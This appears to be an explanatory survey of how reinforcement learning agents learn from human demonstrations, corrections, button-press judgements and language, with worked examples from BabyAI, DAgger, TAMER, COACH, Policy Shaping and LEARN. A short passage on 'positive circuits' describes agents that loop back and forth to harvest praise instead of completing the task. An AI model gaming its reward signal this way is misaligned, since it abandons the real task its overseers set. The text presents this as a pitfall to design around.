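# Teaching reinforcement learning agents through actions or through language

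## The two ways of teaching an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The environment gives the agent a numerical reward when things go well, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward. Game-playing programs learn this way, as do many robots and, in a late stage of their training, large language models. The method takes a great many trials, and one way to reduce the number is to add a human teacher. The teacher can demonstrate, correct, suggest or judge the agent's individual moves. The teacher can also tell the agent in words what to aim for, how the game works or where it went wrong.

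Both ideas are old. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested teaching a machine English and then bringing it up like a child (Najar and Chetouani, 2020, *Reinforcement learning with human advice*). In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer wrote suggestions to a learning agent in a simple programming language. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) aimed to do the same in typed English for the players of RoboCup, a simulated football game. Training by button press, where a person watches the agent and marks its moves as good or bad, grew into its own line of research with the TAMER system of 2009. Today the learner is often a language model. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used written critiques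 and the model's other attempts at the same problem to guide its exploration, and achieved 2.2 times the sample efficiency of training on reward alone.

### Learning from reward alone

In a small grid game, an agent might start in a room with a yellow key, a strip of lava and a locked yellow door. It has to fetch the key, open the door and reach a green square on the other side. Stepping into the lava ends the game. Researchers have used similar games for years and still do. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) includes both a key-and-door task and a lava crossing among its tests.

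The agent's state at each step is its position, the direction it faces, what it carries, and what it can see. It then picks one of seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, open, or declare itself done). It chooses according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy. A complete game produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on.

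Such games usually give a reward only at the end. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a set of grid games with typed instructions, gives a reward of 1 − 0.9n/n_max for a completed mission, where n is the number of moves the agent used and n_max is the number it was allowed. With a limit of 100, an agent that finishes in 20 moves gets 0.82. An agent that fetches the key and opens the door but then runs out of moves gets nothing, the same as an agent that only turns in place.

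What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later ones counting for a little less. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the return of a trajectory τ is

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the value in BabyAI, a reward of 0.82 on the twentieth move is worth about 0.68 at the start. A related quantity is the action value, Q(s, a): the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Anyone who knew the action values of the best policy could play perfectly by taking the highest one each time.

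The agent needs so many games because it learns nothing until it reaches the green square by chance. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, the program plays a game, computes the return, and slightly raises the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed, so a return of zero changes nothing. If the shortest solution takes 20 moves, an agent that presses keys at random has one chance in 7²⁰, about 80 quadrillion, of finding that exact sequence. Less direct routes also succeed, so the real odds are far better, but they shrink with each additional task that must be done in the right order. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) rates two harder games of the same kind as extremely difficult for reinforcement learning alone, for this reason.

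When the agent does succeed, training makes the pickup that mattered more likely, but also the three pointless turns before it. It takes many games to separate the useful moves from the rest, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Newer algorithms learn more from each game, but they also have little to learn from before the first success.

In 2018 Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how many games or demonstrations an agent needs to learn a task. In one of their easier levels, the agent must go to a red ball in a single room that also contains other objects, which takes about five moves. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, an agent learning from reward needed 261,000 to 334,000 games. An agent trained by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict a teacher's move in each recorded situation, needed 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations. On a level where the agent must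 put one object next to another, the figures were 2.2 to 2.7 million games and 245,000 to 323,000 demonstrations.

The teacher in those tests was a program. The researchers estimated that a human teacher would be realistic only with methods that needed at least a thousand times less data. Two years later, *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) used a better network to cut the number of games needed by up to a factor of three, but most of the levels tested still took hundreds of thousands. Researchers still find learning inefficient with larger networks. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward in language-model training as "a single bit of information per rollout", where a rollout is one attempt at the task.

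### Six signals in one game

A teacher can give the agent more than one bit of information. In a demonstration, the teacher uses the keyboard to move the agent around the lava, pick up the key, open the door and step onto the green square. The program records each situation and the key press the teacher chose in response.

A correction starts from the agent's own play. For example, when the agent walks up to the lava and presses "forward", the teacher stops the game, goes back a step and enters "turn right" instead. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a demonstration as independent of the learner's trajectories, whereas a correction adds a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ that the learner produced, such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. Corrections can therefore show the agent how to get away from lava it has approached, which a competent demonstrator may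 never record because they may never go near it.

Action advice comes before the move. When the agent is facing the key, the teacher presses "pick up", and the agent may take the suggestion or try something else. Evaluative feedback comes after the move. The teacher presses "good" when the agent picks up the key, or "bad" when it turns away from the open door. With seven possible actions, the agent can learn from "bad" that one was wrong, but not which of the other six to take. A correction at the same moment also implies that the move was wrong, but it includes the right move. Demonstrations, corrections, action advice and evaluative feedback together make up action-level feedback, since each refers to single moves.

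Sentences can give an agent instructions, but they can also describe the game and what the agent has done in it. The key-and-door game comes with an instruction, which *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as its mission: "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". "Lava ends the game", "the key is behind you" and "you walked straight past the key" are descriptions. They don't specify which action to take, so the agent has to work that out for itself.

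The difference between an instruction and a fact about the world can be small. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave agents a short list of rules for such games, including one against moving forward when lava is in front. This rule is an instruction because it tells the agent how to act, although it applies at every step of every game with lava. "Lava ends the game" gives nearly the same warning by stating a fact about the world.

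Other researchers use these words more loosely. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" used for demonstrations, judgements, constraints and explanations, and "feedback" used for both judging a move and replacing it.

### Medium and level

Teaching signals differ in both medium and level. The medium is the form the signal takes, such as key presses, clicks, speech or text. The level is how much behaviour it covers, which can be a single move, a subgoal, the whole task, or a rule for every game of the kind. Grouping the first four signals as "actions" and the last two as "language", then comparing the two groups, would mix up these properties. For example, saying "left" conveys exactly what pressing the left-turn key does, while a teacher can click on the square in front of the door and, without using any words, cover a dozen moves that the agent must find by itself.

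| Level | Keys or clicks | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A single move | Press the "turn left" key | "Left" |
| A subgoal | Click the square in front of the door | "Go to the door" |
| The whole task | Click the green square | "Get to the green square" |
| A general rule | Tick "forbidden" beside lava in a list of objects | "Never step into lava" |

Several surveys separate how a person expresses a teaching signal from the level of behaviour it addresses. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) sort human feedback along nine dimensions, including how a person expresses it and its temporal granularity, which ranges from one action to the agent's entire behaviour. Najar and Chetouani list buttons, speech, gestures and brain signals as ways to convey the same good-or-bad judgement. They divide instructions into low-level ones, which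 name the next action, and high-level ones, which name a goal.

Sorting by medium alone puts dissimilar systems in the same group. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) groups work by whether the human input is natural language. Its language group includes both a driving system that maps spoken commands to the car's actions and an agent for the video game Montezuma's Revenge that earns extra reward for completing sub-tasks described in sentences. A system in which the human takes the wheel falls in the other group, though grabbing the wheel may give the car the same information as calling out "brake".

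The role of level is clearer in a schoolwork example from *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024), in which a pupil writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the answer wrong, give the correct answer, 35, or say that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. The comment about carrying applies to every sum that involves a carry, provided the pupil understands what carrying is, while the other two responses apply only to this sum.

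That proviso comes with teaching at a high level. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for feedback in general. Fine-grained signals are much easier to learn from, because they show which step deserves the credit, but people find them tedious to give. Coarse signals cover more behaviour but leave the learner to work out which parts of it mattered. Language also requires grounding, which means learning which things in the game "key" and "door" refer to, while a click on the door does not. An experiment that compares key presses for single moves with sentences about goals therefore changes both medium and level, and a difference in the results could come from either.

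### What a fair comparison holds equal

If agents learn the grid game better from one group's written sentences than from another group's demonstrations, we need to know that both groups understood the game equally well before crediting the language. The choice of teacher can matter a good deal. When Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues replaced their hand-written teacher program with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the number of demonstrations needed on the easiest level fell from between 8,400 and 12,400 to between 1,500 and 2,100. They think this is probably because the new teacher had the same network design as the learner, which made its behavior easier to copy.

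Teachers' time has to match as well, and minutes are a better measure of it than the number of signals, because a demonstration of 20 moves, a press of the "bad" key and a paragraph of rules could each count as one signal. Minutes are still an incomplete measure, since a minute of composing advice may tire a person more than a minute of pressing keys. Metz and colleagues recommend recording cognitive load alongside time, by questionnaire or from changes in response times over a session, and accounting for the expertise each signal requires.

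The learner's prior training is easier to overlook. An agent that already reads English doesn't have to learn what "door" means, but only because it was taught earlier. To build their translator in 2004, Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote English versions of 500 statements in RoboCup's formal coaching language, and the resulting program translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly. They tested advice on the players using rules in the formal language, so the players' learning curves don't include this work. Prior training also helps agents learn from actions. A BabyAI agent that had first learned to go to a named object needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to master a picking-up level, while an agent without that training needed 204,000 to 241,000.

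Finally, both agents should take the same test, on layouts that neither has seen and without the teacher. Hillier and colleagues describe a 2023 navigation experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues in which agents that only imitated an expert did well while the expert was there to follow but failed to generalise once it had gone. Song and colleagues' models receive text feedback during training and have to manage without it afterwards.

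An instruction-conditioned policy takes a sentence as input along with the game situation. Because that sentence is itself a form of help at test time, a fair comparison gives it to both agents or to neither. In BabyAI, every agent reads the instruction, whether it learns from reward or from demonstrations. The figures above therefore compare demonstrations with reward and don't show whether language teaches better than actions.

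Researchers can control different factors on this list depending on the kind of study. Theorists can assume what the teacher knows and where the learner starts, then work out the most that each signal could convey. Experiments in which people teach other people are better suited to questions about teaching than to questions about machines, because the learners already speak the language. When people train agents, researchers can measure the teacher's time and frustration directly. Simulated teachers, which are programs that stand in for the human, give the same knowledge through every channel and never tire, so they allow clean comparisons but are a poor guide to the time and frustration of a human teacher. Studies of agents trained on large recordings of human play, and of the corrections that people now give to robots and language-model agents, are closer to practice, but medium, level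 and prior training tend to vary together in them.

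## How an agent learns from demonstrations, corrections and advice

The most direct way to use a teacher's moves is behavioural cloning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, write the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, as

L(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | s))

where a is the action the teacher chose in situation s, and the sum runs over every move of every recorded game. Suppose the teacher pressed "pick up" when facing the key. A policy that gives "pick up" a probability of 0.9 in that situation adds 0.11 to the loss, while a policy that gives it 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore works hardest on the moves that the agent would have got wrong. No reward appears in the formula, so the agent can learn before it has ever reached the green square, and it learns something from each move instead of getting one number for the whole game.

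### Why small errors compound

An agent trained by behavioural cloning may turn the wrong way and end up beside the lava, where the teacher never stood. It has no recorded moves to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) limit how much worse a cloned policy can do than its teacher. Suppose a game lasts T moves, each move receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy gets a share ε of moves wrong in the situations the teacher visited. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε.

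With an error rate of 1 per cent and games of 100 moves, the agent would average one mistake per game if mistakes had no effect on later moves. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, which is every move. A policy can do that badly if it always gets the first move wrong and would have got the other 99 right. Its error rate on the teacher's recordings is exactly 1 per cent, but after the first mistake it may never get back to the situations it knows. If errors are spread evenly over the game instead, about 63 per cent of games contain at least one mistake, and if every move after the first mistake is also wrong, the agent averages 37 wrong moves per game. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a sequence-prediction problem, where a second error can cancel the first, gives about 29.

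The quadratic growth is easier to see in short games. The agent that never recovers averages about 0.5 wrong moves in a 10-move game and about 2 in a 20-move game, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong moves.

Ross and colleagues saw the same problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they trained an agent to copy a human driver on a track that floats in space. Extra laps of data didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The agent that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from further back and so gave no example of what to do right next to one.

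### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The teacher first plays some games, and the program trains a policy that clones the teacher's play. This policy then plays, usually badly, and the program records the situations it reaches. The teacher supplies the action they would have taken in each one. The program adds these new pairs to the old data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the policy that did best in validation. In one variant, the teacher also controls a shrinking share of the moves in the early rounds, so that the data don't fill up with situations only a very poor policy would reach.

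The extra cost is now at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over from there. If the teacher could repair any wrong move at a cost of 1, uTε would be 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 for the agent with a 1 per cent error rate, whereas cloning could lose 100. If a repair cost 5, uTε would be 5. In the grid game, even the teacher cannot repair a step into the lava, so u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning then disappears.

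ε is also defined slightly differently here, as the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations that successive learners reached. A network too simple to handle both the teacher's route and the agent's detours will have a higher ε than it would on the teacher's route alone. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, and a training method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy.

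In the racing game, after 15 rounds of training with one lap of data per round, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. In the Mario game, its best agent covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Researchers have since compared DAgger with both cloning and teaching by language descriptions.

For more than a decade, the contrast between T² and T was the standard argument for interactive teaching. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap came from earlier analyses of cloning, which started from a fixed error rate per move. With the logarithmic loss given above, the bound applies to the chance that the agent departs from the teacher anywhere in a game, and this chance depends on the number of recorded games, not their length. If games last 100 moves and the agent departs from the teacher in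 one game out of 100, it loses at most one move per game on average, however badly it plays afterwards.

The proof assumes that the teacher always makes the same move in the same situation, that the learner's network can represent the teacher's policy, and that one network chooses the moves at every step. Foster and colleagues found that, under these conditions, labelling the learner's own games can't in general reduce the number of games the teacher must label. Consistent with this, the cloned agents in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider did no worse as episodes got longer, when reward was scaled for length.

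That result counts whole games, but a teacher can label just part of a game, so Li and Zhang count individual labels. Their version of DAgger lets the current policy play, picks one situation at random from that game, asks the teacher for the right action there, and updates the policy immediately. Their guarantee is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/μ, where C is how many times more an interactive label costs than a recorded move, R is the most reward a game can give, and μ is the most reward that one mistake loses when the teacher can recover from it. In a 100-move game worth one point per move, where a mistake loses up to 5 points, C has to be well below 20. On four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps each, the method often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. The teacher was a trained network, so the tests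 don't measure C for a human teacher.

All of this works best when the actions are discrete, such as key presses. A learner can match a key press exactly, but it will always get a steering angle slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that cloning errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two possible systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. The teacher's strategy for each system would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the recordings closely will destabilise one of them.

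The result covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time with little or no randomness. In simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better, as did diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on two of these remedies, predicting actions in chunks and collecting more varied data.

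### Taking over only when needed

DAgger has the teacher label situations whether or not the agent was doing well in them. With interventions, the teacher watches the agent play and takes the controls only when something is going wrong. In the grid game, the teacher would leave the agent alone until it turned towards the lava, then steer it back to a safe square and let go. The program stores the situation, the agent's action and the teacher's action, which becomes a training target. As in DAgger, the data come from the learner's own mistakes, but the teacher gives far fewer labels. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective play may also take less effort than labelling each of its moves separately.

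Cloning these corrections treats each one as exactly right. A person who grabs a steering wheel may well turn it too far, and a flexible network will learn the overshoot along with the correction. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a correction as defining a set of acceptable actions that includes the teacher's action and excludes the agent's.

Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The agent steers at 0, and the teacher takes over and steers at 0.6. One version of the method accepts every action within a certain distance of the teacher's, set as a chosen fraction of the gap between the agent's action and the teacher's. With the fraction at one half, the acceptable range is 0.3 to 0.9. Later the agent steers at 0.8 in the same situation and the teacher corrects it to 0.5, which gives a range of 0.35 to 0.65. Only actions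 in this second range satisfy both corrections. Training raises the policy's total probability inside the acceptable range without forcing it onto a single value.

Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions also helps when the teacher indicates only a direction, such as "further right". Earlier methods turned the direction into an exact target by adding a small fixed step to the agent's action, say from 0 to 0.1. If the agent later learns to steer at 0.5, training on that old target moves it back towards 0.1. The set excludes only actions closer to 0 than to 0.1, so it still includes 0.5, and the agent can keep using old corrections.

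Li and colleagues prove that the range narrows to good actions if the agent keeps some probability inside it, the teacher has some chance of correcting every bad action, and each set includes at least one good action. The proof covers repeated corrections in one situation, but with continuous states the same situation rarely comes up twice, so the network has to generalise between similar ones. In their tests, the method was competitive with the best alternatives when corrections were accurate and substantially more robust when they were noisy or incomplete. The method needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits steering wheels and robot arms better than the seven keys of the grid game.

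An agent can learn from action advice using the same methods. It can store a suggestion as a situation paired with an action and learn to imitate it, or it can also apply the suggestion to later moves, as the Newtonian Action Advice algorithm does.

### Judgements read as reward

A press of "bad" doesn't show which action to copy, so cloning can't use it. An obvious alternative is to treat each press as a reward, +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and have the agent maximise the total.

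An agent that treats praise as reward may collect praise instead of finishing the task. Suppose the teacher presses "good" whenever the agent steps towards the door and does nothing when it steps away. Walking straight to the green square in ten praised steps ends the game with a return of about 9.6, at a discount factor of 0.99. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns +1 every second move, which gives a return of about 50. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this problem "positive circuits" and traced it to people's tendency to give more praise than blame.

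Feedback from simulated teachers can also make an agent go in loops. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues added feedback to the reward in a small version of Frogger, where a frog crosses a road. Crossing the road was worth 500 points, but when feedback was rare or inconsistent, the agent could loop endlessly if each piece of feedback was worth more than 1 point. In their small Pac-Man game, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost approached.

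One solution is to stop the agent from looking ahead, as TAMER does. Knox, Taylor and Stone explain in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that the teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, so a press resembles an action value, Q(s, a), more than an ordinary reward. TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's judgement of each action in each situation. It then takes the action with the highest prediction and ignores any later praise. Such an agent won't go back and forth as long as it predicts less praise for stepping back than for stepping forward.

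This gives up some of what reinforcement learning is good at, since the agent can't work out that a move that earns little now leads to a better one later. Knox and Stone (2014) found that agents could learn from human reward while looking ahead if the researchers made the task continuous, so that finishing the game no longer cut the agent off from future praise.

### Judgements read as information about the policy

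TAMER assumes that the same move always deserves the same judgement. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts. In the third, every dog took the same passable route. People judged whether the dog had improved. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable, and −10.8 if it had been good.

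This pattern matches a quantity called the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the return the agent can expect from situation s with its current policy. Suppose three actions have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The middle action has an advantage of about 0.3 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst action, and about −0.3 for one that nearly always takes the best. A teacher who praises the middle action early and criticises it later is therefore being consistent.

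COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, and the last factor is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more probable. It works like REINFORCE with the teacher's press in place of the return. "Good" makes the action more likely, "bad" makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The name stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An unrelated method for directional corrections, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, has the same abbreviation.

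One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a large reward to reinforce the whole manoeuvre. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because TAMER treated the smaller number as a lower estimate of the action's value. With COACH, any praise for an action strengthens it. These results show what COACH can do with one expert trainer, but not how well a novice would do with it.

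Policy Shaping takes a more statistical approach. Griffith and colleagues treat each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, and they assume that a label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action, the probability that the action is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong", Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.94. When the teacher has only one best action in mind, labels on the other actions also count as evidence. Each action's weight is then proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ, which is 4^Δ at C = 0.8.

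The agent also has its own estimate, learned from reward, of how likely each action is to be the best. The program multiplies the two sources together and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) writes the rule as

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_c(a′)

where Pr_q comes from the agent's experience and Pr_c from the teacher's feedback. Here is an invented example in which the agent is facing the key and, for simplicity, has only three actions to choose from:

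| Action | "Right" | "Wrong" | Δ | Feedback weight | Agent's estimate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 3 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.883 |
| Turn left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.034 |
| Move forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.083 |

On its own, the agent would most likely turn left, but five labels from a fairly reliable teacher are enough to make it pick up the key instead. If C were 0.55, the same labels would barely matter, and turning left would stay ahead at 0.41 to 0.30. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) points out that at C = 0.5 the teacher is giving random answers, and the formula ignores them.

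Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping with a program that labelled the agent's moves using a list of best moves. When the program labelled every move correctly, Policy Shaping improved on learning alone by 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, measured relative to the maximum possible reward. Adding the same feedback to the reward improved on it by 0.54 and 0.11. When the program labelled half the moves and 80 per cent of those labels were correct, Policy Shaping still did better in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13, against 0.17 for adding the feedback to the reward.

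Policy Shaping's weakness is that it takes "right" to mean that the action is the best one, while teachers may praise an action only because it is an improvement, the habit COACH was designed for. If a teacher praises a passable move five times for this reason, five later criticisms only bring the count of praise minus criticism back to zero.

### What the teacher has to do

These methods require the teacher's attention at different times. Someone recording demonstrations for cloning can finish before training starts, while a DAgger teacher has to come back after every round. Interventions and button presses need someone watching live, and even a quick reaction can be late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken at least six more actions by the time the trainer pressed the button. COACH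 applied each press to the action from six steps earlier, and TAMER spread it over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press.

The teacher also has to know the controls. Seven keys are easy to learn, but a robot arm may have too many joints for a person to steer at once. Knox and colleagues point out that the buttons for "good" and "bad" can stay the same in every task, whereas demonstrations need new controls for each one. They also expected judging to need less skill, because a person can often see that a move turned out badly without knowing what the best move was.

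Good demonstrations are harder to give in fast games. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020) asked people with no experience of the tasks to balance a pole on a cart, guide a two-jointed arm to a target and land a spacecraft, all in simulation. Many of their demonstrations were poor, especially for the pole and the spacecraft, and even agents trained to copy the successful ones performed inconsistently. The same people then trained agents by pressing keys to show how the situation should change, for instance that the tip of the pole should move left. The program used a learned model of the physics to find an action that would produce that change. Agents trained this way performed better than their teachers had at the controls.

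Participants also found correcting the situation less work than correcting the action. They rated its mental demand about 40 per cent lower for the pole and 16 per cent lower for the arm, and reported less frustration with both. They had no such benefit with the spacecraft. They kept it stable and crashed it less often, but struggled to teach it to land, and it ended up flying off the screen.

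## How an agent learns from language

A typed sentence such as "pick up the key" can't affect an agent's play until grounding connects its words to objects and actions in the game. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why grounding is hard. Instructions leave steps out, so an agent told to jump over a snake may first have to walk up to it. People also describe the same action in different words, such as "jump" or "hop", and at different levels of detail.

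*RoboThink* (2026) uses a language model to compare a robot's intended motion with its actual motion and write feedback for the robot's policy. Simply adding this feedback to the robot's instruction made the robot do worse, because the policy reacted to the presence of extra text and not to its content. *RoboThink* then used DAgger, with a language model supplying the corrections, to teach the policy to act on the feedback. On 11 tasks outside this training, the success rate rose from 7 to 73 per cent in one test condition and from 30 to 48 per cent in another.

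A sentence can change an agent's policy in four main ways. The policy can take the sentence as input, or a separate program can turn the sentence into reward or into advice about actions. If the policy is itself a language model, it can read the teacher's comments directly.

### Policies that read the instruction

With an instruction l as an extra input, the policy becomes π(a | s, l). The simplest way to train this instruction-conditioned policy is behavioural cloning, with the same loss as before:

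L(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | s, l))

In the network that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used for BabyAI, one part turns the instruction into a list of numbers. These numbers scale and shift the features that another part extracts from the agent's view, so the same view can lead to different actions under different instructions. The network learns what "ball" refers to from recorded games, without labels on the objects. When the instruction mentions a ball, the teacher in these games walks towards one, so the network can only predict the teacher's moves well if it connects the word with the object.

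For an agent to learn from language, the right moves have to depend on the sentence. In one BabyAI level, the agent gets an instruction to go to the only object in a room. It can master this level without learning any words, because there is no other object to go to.

Two other levels give an idea of how much data grounding requires. In both, the agent must reach one of several objects in a room, which takes about five moves. When the target is always the red ball, the agent needs the 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations mentioned earlier. When the instruction names a different object each time, it needs 149,000 to 193,000, about three times as many. For an agent that learns from reward, the number of games rises by a similar factor, to between 903,000 and 1.1 million. Walking to the object is no harder, so the agent needs the extra data mostly to learn what the names refer to.

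The agent also has to combine words it knows in new ways, because BabyAI's small grammar produces about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different instructions and the agent will rarely see the same long one twice. On the hardest level, an instruction may ask for a box behind the agent, then a key, then an open door, without mentioning that one of the doors is locked. After a million demonstrations, the original agent completed 77 per cent of these missions. Hui and colleagues raised this to 90.4 per cent with an improved network.

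The agent can also learn from a reward for obeying instructions, rather than by copying a teacher. This requires a program that checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction. Large systems now combine the two methods. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent trained to play commercial 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data is human play, divided into stretches with one instruction each. Some players described their own recordings afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions live and the other carrying them out. Working in pairs links words to actions more reliably, because the player is acting on an instruction already given. After cloning this data, the agent practised on tasks that each had a saved starting point, a written instruction and a program to check for success.

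Researchers have also trained policies on descriptions of what an agent has just done, and taught agents first to follow advice and then to act without it.

### Language turned into reward

Language can also help train an agent without being an input to its policy. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs ladders and dodges skulls to collect keys, became the standard test for this because its rewards are rare. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard algorithm scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. The agent could carry out seven instructions correctly in the first room and still get no reward, because it earns points there only by collecting the key. It got further when the researchers rewarded it for reaching chosen locations along the way.

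Choosing such rewards by hand takes skill, so Goyal and colleagues built LEARN, a system that derives them from ordinary sentences. They cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and asked online workers how they would tell a friend to play the same way. Discarding useless answers such as "Good game!" left 6,870 descriptions. They summarised each stretch of play as the share of time the player spent on each of the game's 18 actions, for instance 60 per cent on "left" and 10 per cent on "jump". They then trained a network to distinguish matching pairs of play and description from mismatched ones, which they made by substituting a different clip's description or generating random action shares.

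When an agent learns a new task, it has one instruction, such as "climb down the ladder". After every move, the network estimates the probability p that the agent's actions so far match the instruction. This gives a score φ = p − (1 − p), and the agent earns an extra reward of

γφ(after the move) − φ(before the move)

If p rises from 0.6 to 0.75, φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295. If the next move takes p back to 0.6, the agent loses 0.302, so it can't collect reward by going back and forth, as it could with plain praise. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under the game's own reward stays optimal when they add this one. A misleading instruction can still slow the agent down, but it doesn't change the best way to play.

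They tested LEARN in 2019 on 15 tasks from the game, with instructions from three different people for each. After 500,000 moves, agents with the language reward had completed a task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without it. The reward significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks and slowed it on one. The network had trouble with the word "jump", probably because players usually jump while moving left or right, and people describe all three actions in similar words. Incomplete instructions also caused problems. On a task that required going left and then down, one worker mentioned only going left under the skulls. LEARN then discouraged the "down" action, and the agent learned no faster than it would have without the reward.

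LEARN uses only the share of each action, with no information about objects or the order of moves. It can therefore use "go left", but not "avoid the skulls" or "go towards the ladder". Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended the method in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. On 15 tasks from the same game, their agents succeeded more often on average than agents trained with LEARN.

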